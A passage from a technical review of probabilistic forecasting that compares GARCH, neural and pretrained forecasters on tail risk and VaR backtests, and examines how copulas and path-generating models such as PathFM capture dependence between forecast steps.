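For large x, the right-hand side shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2L²). If g(0) = 0 and L = 2, the chance of an output beyond 10 is at most 6 in 10 million, and the chance of one beyond 20 is at most 1.5 × 10⁻²³. For a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the corresponding chances are 0.2% and 0.03%. A sampler with many steps has the same problem if each step has a bounded slope, because the slope of the whole chain is then bounded too.

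In *Quant GANs*, Wiese, Knobloch and colleagues (2019) proved a related result, that all moments of the raw output of their adversarial model of share returns are finite, whereas a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom has an infinite third absolute moment. These results concern the far tail. A steep enough function can still match the 1% quantile, so a bounded slope does not by itself explain a poor 1% VaR forecast.

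Quant GAN gets heavy tails from the Lambert W transform, which stretches a standardized value u to

u × exp( δu²/2 ).

With δ = 0.2, a value of 2 becomes 3.0 and a value of 4 becomes 19.8. The transform's slope grows without limit, so the bound no longer applies. Wiese and colleagues apply the inverse transform to the returns before training, so the network learns from data closer to a normal distribution. They then apply the transform to the network's output.

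Another remedy is to start from Student-t noise. A function with a bounded slope can then produce heavy tails, but if its slope also stays above some positive minimum, it can't change how fast they decay. In that case, the tails of the noise must decay at the same rate as those of the series. Models such as Lag-Llama avoid the problem by drawing each value directly from a Student-t distribution.

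Extreme value theory offers a further option, the generalized Pareto distribution. For many distributions, it approximates the excess x over a high threshold u:

P( X > u + x | X > u ) ≈ ( 1 + ξx/β )^(−1/ξ).

Suppose 5% of daily losses exceed 2%, with β = 1% and ξ = 0.25. The formula gives a 1% VaR of 4.0% and a 0.1% VaR of 8.6%. With an exponential tail (ξ approaching 0), the two VaRs would be 3.6% and 5.9%, so the shape of the tail matters far more at the 0.1% level. Fitting the formula to a sampler's own draws smooths them but cannot correct a wrong tail, because that correction requires real forecast errors.

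In *Heads, Not Backbones*, He and Zhang (2026) use monthly S&P 500 returns to test networks that output a mixture of four Gaussians. The mixture's quantile loss was 8.9% lower at the 5% level than that of point forecasts with a fixed normal spread, but 7.2% higher at the 1% level. They attribute the higher loss to the Gaussians' thin tails and propose adding a Pareto tail, which they have not tested. Thin tails cannot be the whole explanation, since the mixture made one network's tail much wider, raising the average loss it forecast for the worst 2.5% of cases from 9.75% to 14.02%.

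### How GARCH carries volatility forward

In Engle's example, tomorrow's forecast variance came to 4.34, a standard deviation of 2.08%. Suppose that tomorrow's return then misses its mean by 6 percentage points. With the same weights, the variance for the following day is

0.02 × 1 + 0.9 × 4.34 + 0.08 × 36 = 6.81,

a standard deviation of 2.61%. With normal shocks and a mean of zero, the 1% VaR rises from 4.8% to 6.1% overnight.

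For later days, the expected variance moves back towards its long-run value V:

E σ²(T+h) = V + (α + β)^(h−1) × ( σ²(T+1) − V ).

Here α + β is 0.98, so half of the excess variance disappears in about 34 days. Over several days, GARCH produces fat tails even with normal shocks, because each day's shock affects the scale of the next day's return. The multi-day return therefore depends on products of shocks, and the slope of a product is unbounded.

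Many banks use a simpler method called historical simulation, which treats roughly the last 250 daily returns as the forecast distribution for tomorrow and ignores today's volatility. *Deep generative modeling for financial time series with application in VaR* (Ericson, Zhu and colleagues at Wells Fargo, 2024) describes a "filtered" version that divides each past return by the volatility estimated for that day, then multiplies it by the volatility forecast for tomorrow. If that forecast is 2.08%, a 3% loss from a day with 1% volatility becomes a 6.2% loss.

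### Counting and timing the exceedances

An exceedance is a day on which the loss is larger than the VaR forecast. If the forecasts are right, the number of exceedances A in T days has a binomial distribution with probability α. Kupiec's test compares α with the observed rate a = A/T:

LR = 2 ln[ (1 − a)^(T−A) a^A ] − 2 ln[ (1 − α)^(T−A) α^A ].

The test rejects the model at the 5% significance level when the statistic exceeds 3.84. It is weak over short periods. With 250 days of 1% VaR forecasts, a model passes if it has one to six exceedances, so a model whose true exceedance rate is 2% passes about three times in four.

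The timing of exceedances matters too, because clusters show that the forecast reacts too slowly. Christoffersen's independence test compares the chance of an exceedance the day after another one with the chance on other days. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) reports a GARCH backtest on a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The 1% VaR was exceeded on six of 572 days, a rate of 1.05%, which is close to the expected 1%. But the independence statistic was 20.87, far above the cutoff of 3.84. The statistic takes this value if three of the six exceedances came the day after another. The 5% VaR also had an acceptable exceedance rate (4.20%) but failed the independence test.

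### Why ordinary CRPS says little about tails

These tests can reject a model, but ranking the models that pass requires a score. Suppose returns are standard normal on 99% of days and the other 1% bring a crash of ten standard deviations. A forecast that leaves out the crash has an expected CRPS only 0.14% above the minimum, because its cumulative probabilities are wrong by at most one percentage point and CRPS squares that error. But its log score would be about 51 on each crash day, versus an average of 1.4 on ordinary days.

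A threshold-weighted CRPS concentrates on the region of interest:

∫ w(x) ( F(x) − 1{y ≤ x} )² dx.

The weight w(x) might be 1 for returns below −3 and 0 elsewhere. The score is still proper because it is a weighted sum of Brier scores. In the example, omitting the crash now raises the expected score by 1.0%, seven times the relative increase under ordinary CRPS. This increase is still small, and detecting it would take many crashes. The weights must be fixed in advance. Averaging ordinary CRPS over the crash days alone would favour a forecaster who predicts a crash every day.

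The quantile loss at the 1% level is also a proper score for the tail, and VaR studies commonly use it.

### Networks against GARCH on returns

Goel and colleagues ran the largest of the VaR backtests here, on an index of 100 large companies and 91 of its member shares. The test period covers 2,268 days from January 2015 to September 2023. They compared an early version of TimesFM, a pretrained quantile forecaster, with historical simulation, GARCH, and a generalized autoregressive score (GAS) model, which directly updates the VaR after each return. The table shows how many of the 92 assets passed each test at the 5% significance level. The joint test covers the number and timing of VaR breaches.

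| Model | 1% VaR: count | 1% VaR: joint | Median loss | 5% VaR: count | 5% VaR: joint | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | 65 | 67 | 0.061 | 87 | 62 | 0.189 |
| GAS | 56 | 61 | 0.060 | 81 | 66 | 0.186 |
| GARCH, skewed Student-t | 56 | 57 | 0.062 | 59 | 47 | 0.199 |
| GARCH, normal | 11 | 12 | 0.065 | 67 | 52 | 0.199 |
| Historical simulation | 64 | 37 | 0.067 | 78 | 10 | 0.202 |

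Fine-tuned TimesFM and GAS performed about equally well. GARCH with Student-t shocks was close behind on the median 1% loss, but its mean 5% loss was much worse than TimesFM's (0.221 against 0.189) because it did very badly on some shares. Its parameters were estimated on data up to 2014 and then kept fixed for almost nine years, which may have contributed, although TimesFM was also fine-tuned only on data up to 2014. Historical simulation did well on the count but badly on the joint test, which shows why timing matters.

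Without fine-tuning, TimesFM provided no quantile below 10%. At the 10% level, it passed the count test for only 24 assets, compared with 91 after fine-tuning, but its mean quantile loss was just 1% higher than the fine-tuned model's.

GARCH's results vary widely between studies. *Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance* (2025) backtested 5% VaR on the S&P 500 over 1,257 days from 2020 to 2024. Losses exceeded the VaR forecasts of a recurrent network (LSTM) on 5.4% of days, and the network passed both tests. Losses exceeded the forecasts of GARCH with Student-t shocks on 10.3% of days, and the model clearly failed the count test. If returns were normal, that rate would mean its volatility forecasts were about 23% too low. The 4.20% rate in the other S&P 500 backtest suggests that the failure comes from the period or the implementation rather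 than from GARCH itself. Estimation windows also differ greatly, and *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks* (2025) fits its GARCH benchmark to only 250 days of returns.

In a study by He and Zhang, GARCH forecast better than neural networks at short horizons. The study used monthly S&P 500 returns from 1871 to 2023, and its baseline was a network that predicts a normal distribution with constant spread. One month ahead, GARCH with Gaussian-mixture shocks had a CRPS 12.9% below the baseline's, compared with 6.4% for the best network. This GARCH model also did best on daily returns at every horizon up to 20 days. On monthly returns six months ahead, however, its CRPS was 50.5% above the baseline's. He and Zhang attribute this to GARCH's volatility forecast returning to its long-run average. But a forecast at that average has a constant spread, like the baseline's,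 and should score about the same. The large gap suggests a problem in how the experiment built or scored the longer forecasts.

The one-month VaR backtest in He and Zhang covers five periods of 128 months each. At the 1% level, the best network had ten exceedances in total and GARCH had nine. He and Zhang report that the network passed the count test in all five periods and GARCH in only three. These pass rates do not fit the counts, because failing a period takes at least five exceedances and GARCH would have needed at least ten to fail two.

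The evidence on adversarial and diffusion models is also mixed. Ericson and colleagues compared 14 models on US dollar yield curves and simulated data, using distribution distances, autocorrelation and backtests. Historical simulation, GARCH and a GAN trained with the Wasserstein distance performed best, ahead of the diffusion model and the variational autoencoder. Wiese and colleagues report that Quant GAN outperformed a GARCH model on the S&P 500 from May 2009 to December 2018. However, they compared generated paths with the index on statistical properties such as volatility clustering, and did not backtest daily VaR forecasts. Their sample also excludes the crashes of 2008 and 2020.

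None of these studies backtests DeepAR or a pretrained sampler such as Sundial against GARCH. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) includes Sundial, but tests point forecasts of volatility, not return distributions. Realized volatility is computed from price changes within the day, measured here every five minutes. The paper compares nine pretrained models with eight econometric ones on 50 shares, currencies and futures. Its main benchmark is Log-HAR, a regression of log volatility on its recent daily, weekly and monthly averages.

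Tiny Time Mixers, a very small model, was the only pretrained model to beat Log-HAR at all horizons (1, 5 and 22 days), and its average loss one day ahead was just 1.6% lower. Sundial roughly matched Log-HAR one day ahead, while the worst pretrained model's loss was 54% higher. Several pretrained models beat Log-HAR on squared error but not on QLIKE, the main measure, because they forecast lower variances. QLIKE penalizes underestimating the variance more than overestimating it by the same factor, and underestimating is the more dangerous mistake in risk management. If the true variance is 4, a forecast of 2 has a QLIKE loss of 0.31 and a forecast of 8 a loss of 0.19, whereas squared error penalizes the higher forecast more.

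GARCH may be too easy a benchmark when intraday prices are available. On S&P 500 futures, *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) found that classical models using intraday data separated risky days from calm ones better than GARCH-type models did, and had better overall scores for 1% and 5% VaR. But tests rejected the intraday models' calibration more often.

### Correcting a network's intervals with GARCH

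A neural forecaster and GARCH can also work together. The method in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* leaves the network unchanged and proceeds as follows:

1. Summarize the spread of each forecast as a single number, by fitting a normal distribution to its quantiles.
2. Divide past forecast errors by this spread.
3. Fit a GARCH-type model to the scaled errors and forecast their standard deviation s.
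4. Multiply the next forecast's spread by s, and set the interval using the fitted error distribution.

Suppose the GARCH model has ω = 0.1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, and its stated spread s is 1. After an error of 4, s² becomes 0.1 + 0.1 × 16 + 0.8 = 2.5, so the next interval is 58% wider. Quantile tracking, a conformal method, would widen the interval by the same fixed amount however large the miss.

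The paper proves that this gives GARCH an advantage right after a jump in volatility. If the jump is large enough and the first error is typical of the new level, the GARCH interval for the next step is closer to the correct width than quantile tracking's. But it can still be far too narrow. With α = 0.1, it is only about √0.1, or 32%, of the correct width after a very large jump.

The experiments measured the coverage of 80% intervals from Chronos, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5 in rolling windows of 100 forecasts. The table shows how far this local coverage typically was from 80%, in percentage points, before and after correction, averaged over the three models. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points if the forecasts were independent.

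| Dataset | Steps 1–4 | Steps 5–8 | Steps 9–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 7.8 → 4.9 | 8.0 → 6.6 | 8.9 → 8.1 |
| Colorado River flow | 10.1 → 6.1 | 13.0 → 8.9 | 17.3 → 11.2 |
| Electricity demand | 8.8 → 5.2 | 10.8 → 6.2 | 12.3 → 7.4 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 8.1 → 6.4 | 8.9 → 7.9 | 9.5 → 9.5 |

The correction helped on every dataset in the first eight steps. According to the paper, it weakens beyond four to eight steps, as the GARCH forecast returns to its average. In steps 9–16, the gain nearly disappeared for bike rentals and nitrogen dioxide but remained large for the other two datasets. The weakness is greater for 95% intervals, which depend more on the assumed shape of the tails. On the river data, adaptive conformal inference became competitive for long-horizon 95% intervals. The experiments included no financial returns, so they do not show whether the correction would improve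 a pretrained model's VaR forecasts.

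## When are whole sample paths worth more than separate quantiles?

The GARCH correction sets an interval for one future step at a time. The leading pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0, also describe each step separately. A user who needs the dependence between steps has to add it afterwards or choose a model that generates whole paths.

### Why the leading models output quantiles

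Speed is one reason to forecast quantiles instead of sampling whole paths. Chronos-T5 needs 64 sequential calls to sample a 64-step path. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) reports that its successor outputs 21 quantiles for every step in a single call and forecasts 300 series per second on one mid-range graphics processor. Google made a similar change to TimesFM because earlier versions forecast one patch at a time, which was slow and let errors build up (Jain and Sen, 2026, *TimesFM-3*).

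TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 avoid this with contiguous patch masking. During training, the model learns to fill in runs of consecutive missing patches. When it forecasts, the horizon is one more missing run, and the model fills in the whole run with a single call.

Quantile forecasts also suit the public benchmarks, which score the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) trains Datadog's model on the quantile loss averaged over the same nine levels, so apart from scaling, the training objective is nearly the same as the benchmarks' metric.

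The stated reason for dropping Toto 1.0's Student-t mixture was that it became numerically unstable as the models grew and could diverge when predictions approached zero. The quantile loss is steadier because its slope doesn't depend on the size of the error. At the 90% level, the slope is −0.9 if the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 if it is below, whether the miss is 1 unit or 1,000.

A model can forecast only a limited number of steps in a single call. Khwaja and colleagues found Toto 2.0 generally stable up to about 768 steps on synthetic signals. For longer horizons, it can feed its median forecast back in as input, which made other models overconfident in earlier tests. *t0* covers 1,024 steps in one call, then extends five copies of the context, one for each of its quantiles. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) also trains on quantile loss but forecasts the horizon recursively.

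These quantiles can be very good for a single step. A later paper on Amazon's model, *Chronos-2* (2026), compares it with other models that support extreme quantiles and reports that it had the best calibration on 23 of 24 combinations of measure and interval.

### What separate quantiles leave open

If a quantile forecaster correctly gives each of the next ten days a 10% chance that deliveries will overflow a warehouse, the chance of at least one overflow during those ten days could still be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

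| Dependence between days | Any overflow in ten days | First overflow within three days | Expected overflow days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days overflow together or not at all | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Days are independent | 65% | 27% | 1 |
| Exactly one day overflows, each equally likely | 100% | 30% | 1 |

The marginals determine the expected number of overflow days, but not the chance of an overflow or its timing. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, prove more generally that infinitely many joint distributions share the same marginals but give different probabilities for events that depend on the path.

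One classification lists six common forecasting tasks. Quantiles are enough for the first, an interval around each individual time step. The other five need a joint distribution: bands that contain the whole path, probabilities of events over the horizon, threshold crossings, totals over a window, and realistic scenarios.

A band meant to contain the whole path with a given probability requires a joint distribution, which is easy to overlook. If a model gives a correct 95% interval for each of the next 24 hours, and the hours are independent, all 24 values fall inside their intervals only 29% of the time. With sample paths, a forecaster can scale each path's deviations from the centre by the spread at each hour, find the largest, and widen the band until it contains 95% of the paths in full.

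### DeepAR with its paths shuffled

Salinas and colleagues used real data to measure how much dependence between weeks matters. They took DeepAR's sample paths for the smaller Amazon set of 39,700 products and shuffled each week's values across the paths, as in the shop's two-day example.

Shuffling had no effect on the forecast for a single week. Over nine weeks, it made the forecast of total sales less calibrated and raised its quantile loss at the 90% level by 10%. On the same products, DeepAR's 90% loss for total sales over the first eight weeks was 19% lower than the state space model's. A 10% increase would reduce a lead of that size to about 11%.

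This is fairly direct evidence, since only the dependence changed. But it covers one retailer and one forecast date, and shuffling would do less harm where sales depend less on the preceding weeks.

### Copulas

Shuffling removes dependence without touching the marginals. A copula does the reverse and adds dependence to marginals that are already there. It describes the joint distribution of ranks, where the rank of a value is the probability that its marginal distribution puts at or below it. In the shop example, the path (8.5, 5.8) has ranks of 69% and 32%. Sklar's theorem guarantees that any joint distribution F splits into its marginals F₁, …, F_H and a copula C:

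F(y₁, …, y_H) = C( F₁(y₁), …, F_H(y_H) ).

The Gaussian copula is the most common choice. It generates a path in three steps:

1. Draw one standard normal value for each future step, with chosen correlations between them.
2. Convert each value to a rank with the normal cumulative distribution function.
3. Look up the quantile at that rank in the forecast for that step.

Only the ranks have a Gaussian structure. The forecast for each step can keep any shape, including skewed or many-peaked ones.

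*TACTiS* (2022) learns both parts with a transformer. Normalizing flows model the marginals, and an "attentional copula" generates the ranks one at a time, using attention to condition each on the context and the ranks already drawn. The ranks must be uniform at every step, or they would distort the marginals. TACTiS encourages this by training on random orderings of the values, because the first rank in any ordering is drawn from a uniform distribution. *TACTiS-2* (2023) trains the marginals first and the copula second, so the copula no longer has to be correct under every ordering.

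### Joining quantiles without training

A user of Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3 has the marginals and needs only a copula. The two simplest choices are independent ranks and a single rank shared by all steps, which makes the steps fully dependent. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, propose a compromise. They use a Gaussian copula in which the correlation between steps i and j is

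ρ^|i−j|,

where ρ is the correlation between successive values in the context. This is the correlation pattern of a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). They interpolate between the model's quantiles and extend the tails beyond the outermost ones.

AR(1) ranks are an approximation even when the series is an AR(1) process. In the shop example, successive values have a correlation of 0.8, but the forecasts for the next two days have a correlation of only 0.62, because the second day adds a new shock. AR(1) ranks would therefore give the two-day total a variance of 4.69 instead of the true 4.24, which is closer than independent ranks (2.64) or a shared rank (5.20).

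Baron and colleagues compared their copula method with sampling one step at a time from the same models, drawing ten paths per series on standard business and economic datasets. The copula's variogram scores were generally similar or better, and its CRPS was often better too, especially at longer horizons. They attribute the improvement in CRPS to avoiding the errors that build up when a model processes its own output. On daily M4 data, the copula was 3.7 times as fast as step-by-step sampling for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times as fast for TiRex and 100 times as fast for TimesFM.

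That experiment changed the marginals as well as the dependence. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, varied only the dependence. For each series and step, they fixed a set of 100 values taken from the model's quantiles and used each method only to group those values into paths. They tested Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 on 14 tasks with several series each. The table shows how much each method lowered the scores compared with independent ranks.

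| How the values are joined | Energy score | Variogram score, across steps | Variogram score, across series |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) ranks over time | 2.7% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| Past correlations between series | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Both | 2.5% | 21.6% | 4.7% |
| Rank patterns copied from past windows | 1.8% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

The small change in the energy score is not surprising, since it also barely changed when dependence was missing in the café example. When both kinds of dependence were included, the improvement across steps appeared on all 14 datasets and the improvement across series on 11. Setting ρ to a fixed high value, without estimating it, gave much of the benefit over time. So most of the gain seems to come from knowing that high values tend to follow high values, and relatively little from measuring how strong that tendency is.

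These methods assume that dependence in the past carries over to the future, which can fail when conditions change. A simple AR(1) pattern also can't represent one series following another with a delay.

### PathFM

Amazon's PathFM, released in October 2026, learns the dependence instead. Yao and colleagues trained it by flow matching on complete futures, so it turns one draw of noise into a full path for all the series together. The training data has 83 million rows, some real and some synthetic. The model comes in two versions, with 126 million and about 300 million parameters.

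PathFM needs fewer calls per path thanks to distillation, in which a fast "student" network learns from a slow "teacher":

1. Divide the route from noise to data into 20 intervals.
2. From the starting point, have the student predict the velocities for all 20 intervals in one call.
3. Pick an interval and add up the student's predicted moves before it, to find where the student would be at that point.
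4. Ask the teacher for the correct velocity there, and adjust the student's prediction towards it.

To generate a path, the student computes all 20 moves in one call, or 10 in each of two calls, and adds them up. Together, the moves can follow a curved route. For the machine that draws 0 or 100 kilowatts, one ordinary step lands on 50, but the student's 20 velocities can add up to either 0 or 100, depending on the noise.

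In a controlled comparison, the student scored slightly higher with one call than the teacher did with ten, both on fev-bench and on whole paths. The refinement on fair CRPS described earlier then brought a further small gain.

Two other techniques make small sets of paths more accurate and reduce the computation they need. The model processes the context once and shares the result between paths. It also spreads out the starting noise. For each future value, it divides the normal distribution into 32 equally likely ranges and randomly assigns a different range to each of 32 paths. On fev-bench, 32 paths produced this way were almost as accurate as 256 independent ones.

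The 126-million-parameter version of PathFM generated 32 paths of 288 steps in 51.6 milliseconds on an NVIDIA L4 processor. Chronos-2 with independent ranks took 22.5 milliseconds, Sundial 69.6 and TimesFM-3 160.6. The larger PathFM, which has the best scores, takes about twice as long as the smaller one.

### Whole-path scores on 94 tasks

To test the paths, Yao and colleagues built fps-bench from 94 of the 100 fev-bench tasks. It uses six scores:

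- the energy score of the path
- the energy score of its first value and its step-to-step changes
- the variogram score
- the CRPS of the total
- the CRPS of the peak
- the CRPS of the first crossing time, meaning the first step above the highest value in the latest stretch of context

The benchmark combines them into a skill score like fev-bench's, where higher is better and zero matches the seasonal naive forecast. The quantile models in the table use AR(1) ranks, the best method tested for them, and all models use 32 paths.

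| Model | Overall | Energy | Variogram | Total | Peak | First crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathFM-300M | 0.5458 | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.548 | 0.523 | 0.592 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.5446 | 0.506 | 0.617 | 0.559 | 0.486 | 0.617 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.5274 | 0.493 | 0.608 | 0.538 | 0.472 | 0.586 |
| Toto 2.0 | 0.4984 | 0.457 | 0.564 | 0.502 | 0.424 | 0.588 |
| Sundial | 0.4009 | 0.377 | 0.507 | 0.428 | 0.300 | 0.412 |
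| Toto 1.0 | 0.2462 | 0.263 | 0.382 | 0.404 | −0.137 | 0.483 |

PathFM and TimesFM-3 performed about equally overall, with PathFM ahead by 0.0011 (95% interval −0.0100 to 0.0129). PathFM did better on peaks, while TimesFM-3 did better on totals and first crossings, two of the quantities usually given as reasons to generate paths. Sundial and Toto 1.0, which generate their own paths, did much worse. Good marginals joined by a crude rule can therefore beat paths from a weaker sampler.

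The rule for choosing ranks does affect the results, though. TimesFM-3 scored 0.4918 with independent ranks and 0.4741 with a shared rank. Moving from independent to AR(1) ranks lowered its average loss by about 10%, and more elaborate copulas did no better than AR(1).

To test whether PathFM's learned dependence adds anything, Yao and colleagues kept every value in 128 of its paths and changed only which values were grouped into the same path. The original paths scored 0.5524, those regrouped using AR(1) ranks scored 0.5321, and those regrouped using independent ranks scored 0.4668. Learned dependence therefore beat AR(1) ranks by a statistically significant 0.0203, but AR(1) ranks recovered about three quarters of the score lost with independent ranks.

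PathFM gains most when there is little history for estimating ρ. With 64 past values, it scored 0.434 against 0.403 for TimesFM-3, a significant difference. With up to 8,192 past values, the lead shrank to 0.007 and was no longer significant.

On 35 tasks with several series, PathFM-300M had a cross-series variogram score of 0.1407 (lower is better). TimesFM-3 scored 0.1452 with independent ranks and 0.1415 with ranks correlated over time and between series. Only PathFM-300M's advantage over the version with independent ranks is distinguishable from chance.

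The same team developed PathFM, built fps-bench and chose its scores, so an outside test would be stronger evidence. The rankings stop at 26 September 2026. Yao and colleagues list but did not test three newer models from that period, all of which predict separate quantiles.

### Chaotic systems

PathFM's clearest advantage is on chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting state grow until no forecast can follow the true path. A good model should still visit the same states about as often as the real system does.

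Yao and colleagues trained separate versions of PathFM on simulated chaotic trajectories and compared them with PANDA, a pretrained model for chaotic systems, and with fine-tuned Chronos-T5 and Chronos-2. The first two columns of the table show the percentage error of point forecasts. The other columns compare 4,096-step continuations with the true behaviour of 135 systems, based on the states they visit and the frequencies at which they oscillate. Lower is better in every column.

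| Model | Error, 64 steps | Error, 512 steps | States visited | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 | 24.8 | 47.2 | 0.41 | 0.148 |
| Chronos-2 | 21.1 | 40.1 | 9.69 | 0.269 |
| PANDA | 19.1 | 41.2 | 0.59 | 0.195 |
| PathFM, ten calls per block | 16.5 | 34.5 | 0.25 | 0.061 |
| PathFM, two calls per block | 16.7 | 35.0 | 0.32 | 0.066 |
| Held-out true trajectories | – | – | 0.05 | 0.014 |

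The long continuations do not compare the models on equal terms, because PathFM and Chronos-T5 fed back their own samples, while Chronos-2 and PANDA fed back point forecasts, which tend to lose variance over a long run. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, the plotted Chronos-2 and PANDA forecasts collapsed within 256 steps. Sampling from Chronos-2's quantiles might have prevented some of this collapse. Chronos-2's average of 9.69 probably reflects a few forecasts that diverged, because its average was only 1.11 on the 30 systems absent from PathFM's training data.

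Chronos-T5 is a fairer comparison because it also samples. With two calls, PathFM had 23% to 60% lower errors than Chronos-T5 on the four measures of long-run behaviour, two of which are in the table, so sampling alone does not explain PathFM's results. PathFM's continuations are still much further from the true behaviour than held-out trajectories are.

### Paths in planning decisions

A better path score is useful only if it leads to better decisions, and few studies test this. The most detailed evidence here comes from Wang and colleagues, whose production plans improved with DeepAR's scenarios. Their plans account for the costs of production setups, overtime, storage and late deliveries, and can be based on either the average forecast or several sample paths at once.

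On sales data from the grocery chain Favorita, planning with 15 DeepAR sample paths consistently beat planning with the model's average forecast. On Walmart data, the average forecast gave better plans than nine paths did at horizons of four and five weeks. DeepAR's average forecast also beat sample paths from simpler statistical models on the Walmart data, so forecast accuracy mattered more there than using a more sophisticated planning method.

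The forecasting models differed most with a cautious planner that used no sample paths and assumed that demand in every period would equal the top of the 90% interval. Over 12 periods on the Favorita data, its extra cost compared with perfect foresight was 33% with DeepAR, 143% with a moving-average model and 151% with an AR(1) model. DeepAR did better because its intervals for single periods were narrower, not because of its joint distribution.

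The study is therefore stronger evidence for the value of better forecasts in general than for that of paths. The AR(1) model generates dependent paths too, so the comparison never removes dependence. The researchers also drew the Walmart series from a subset on which the forecasting methods clearly differed in accuracy, and they judged every plan against the single future that occurred. Planning once with DeepAR's paths and once with shuffled copies would isolate the value of dependence.

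The simulated solar plant described earlier comes closer to such a test, since removing only the correlations cost its operator 2.3% of profit.

A shop that cares only about weekly totals can avoid the problem by adding up its past sales by week and asking a quantile forecaster for next week's total directly, though the forecaster then has only a seventh as many past values as context. This doesn't work when the order of events matters. If a shop restocks every few days, the cost of its plan depends on the whole path, because a busy Monday followed by a quiet Tuesday can leave the shelves empty when the same sales in reverse order would not.
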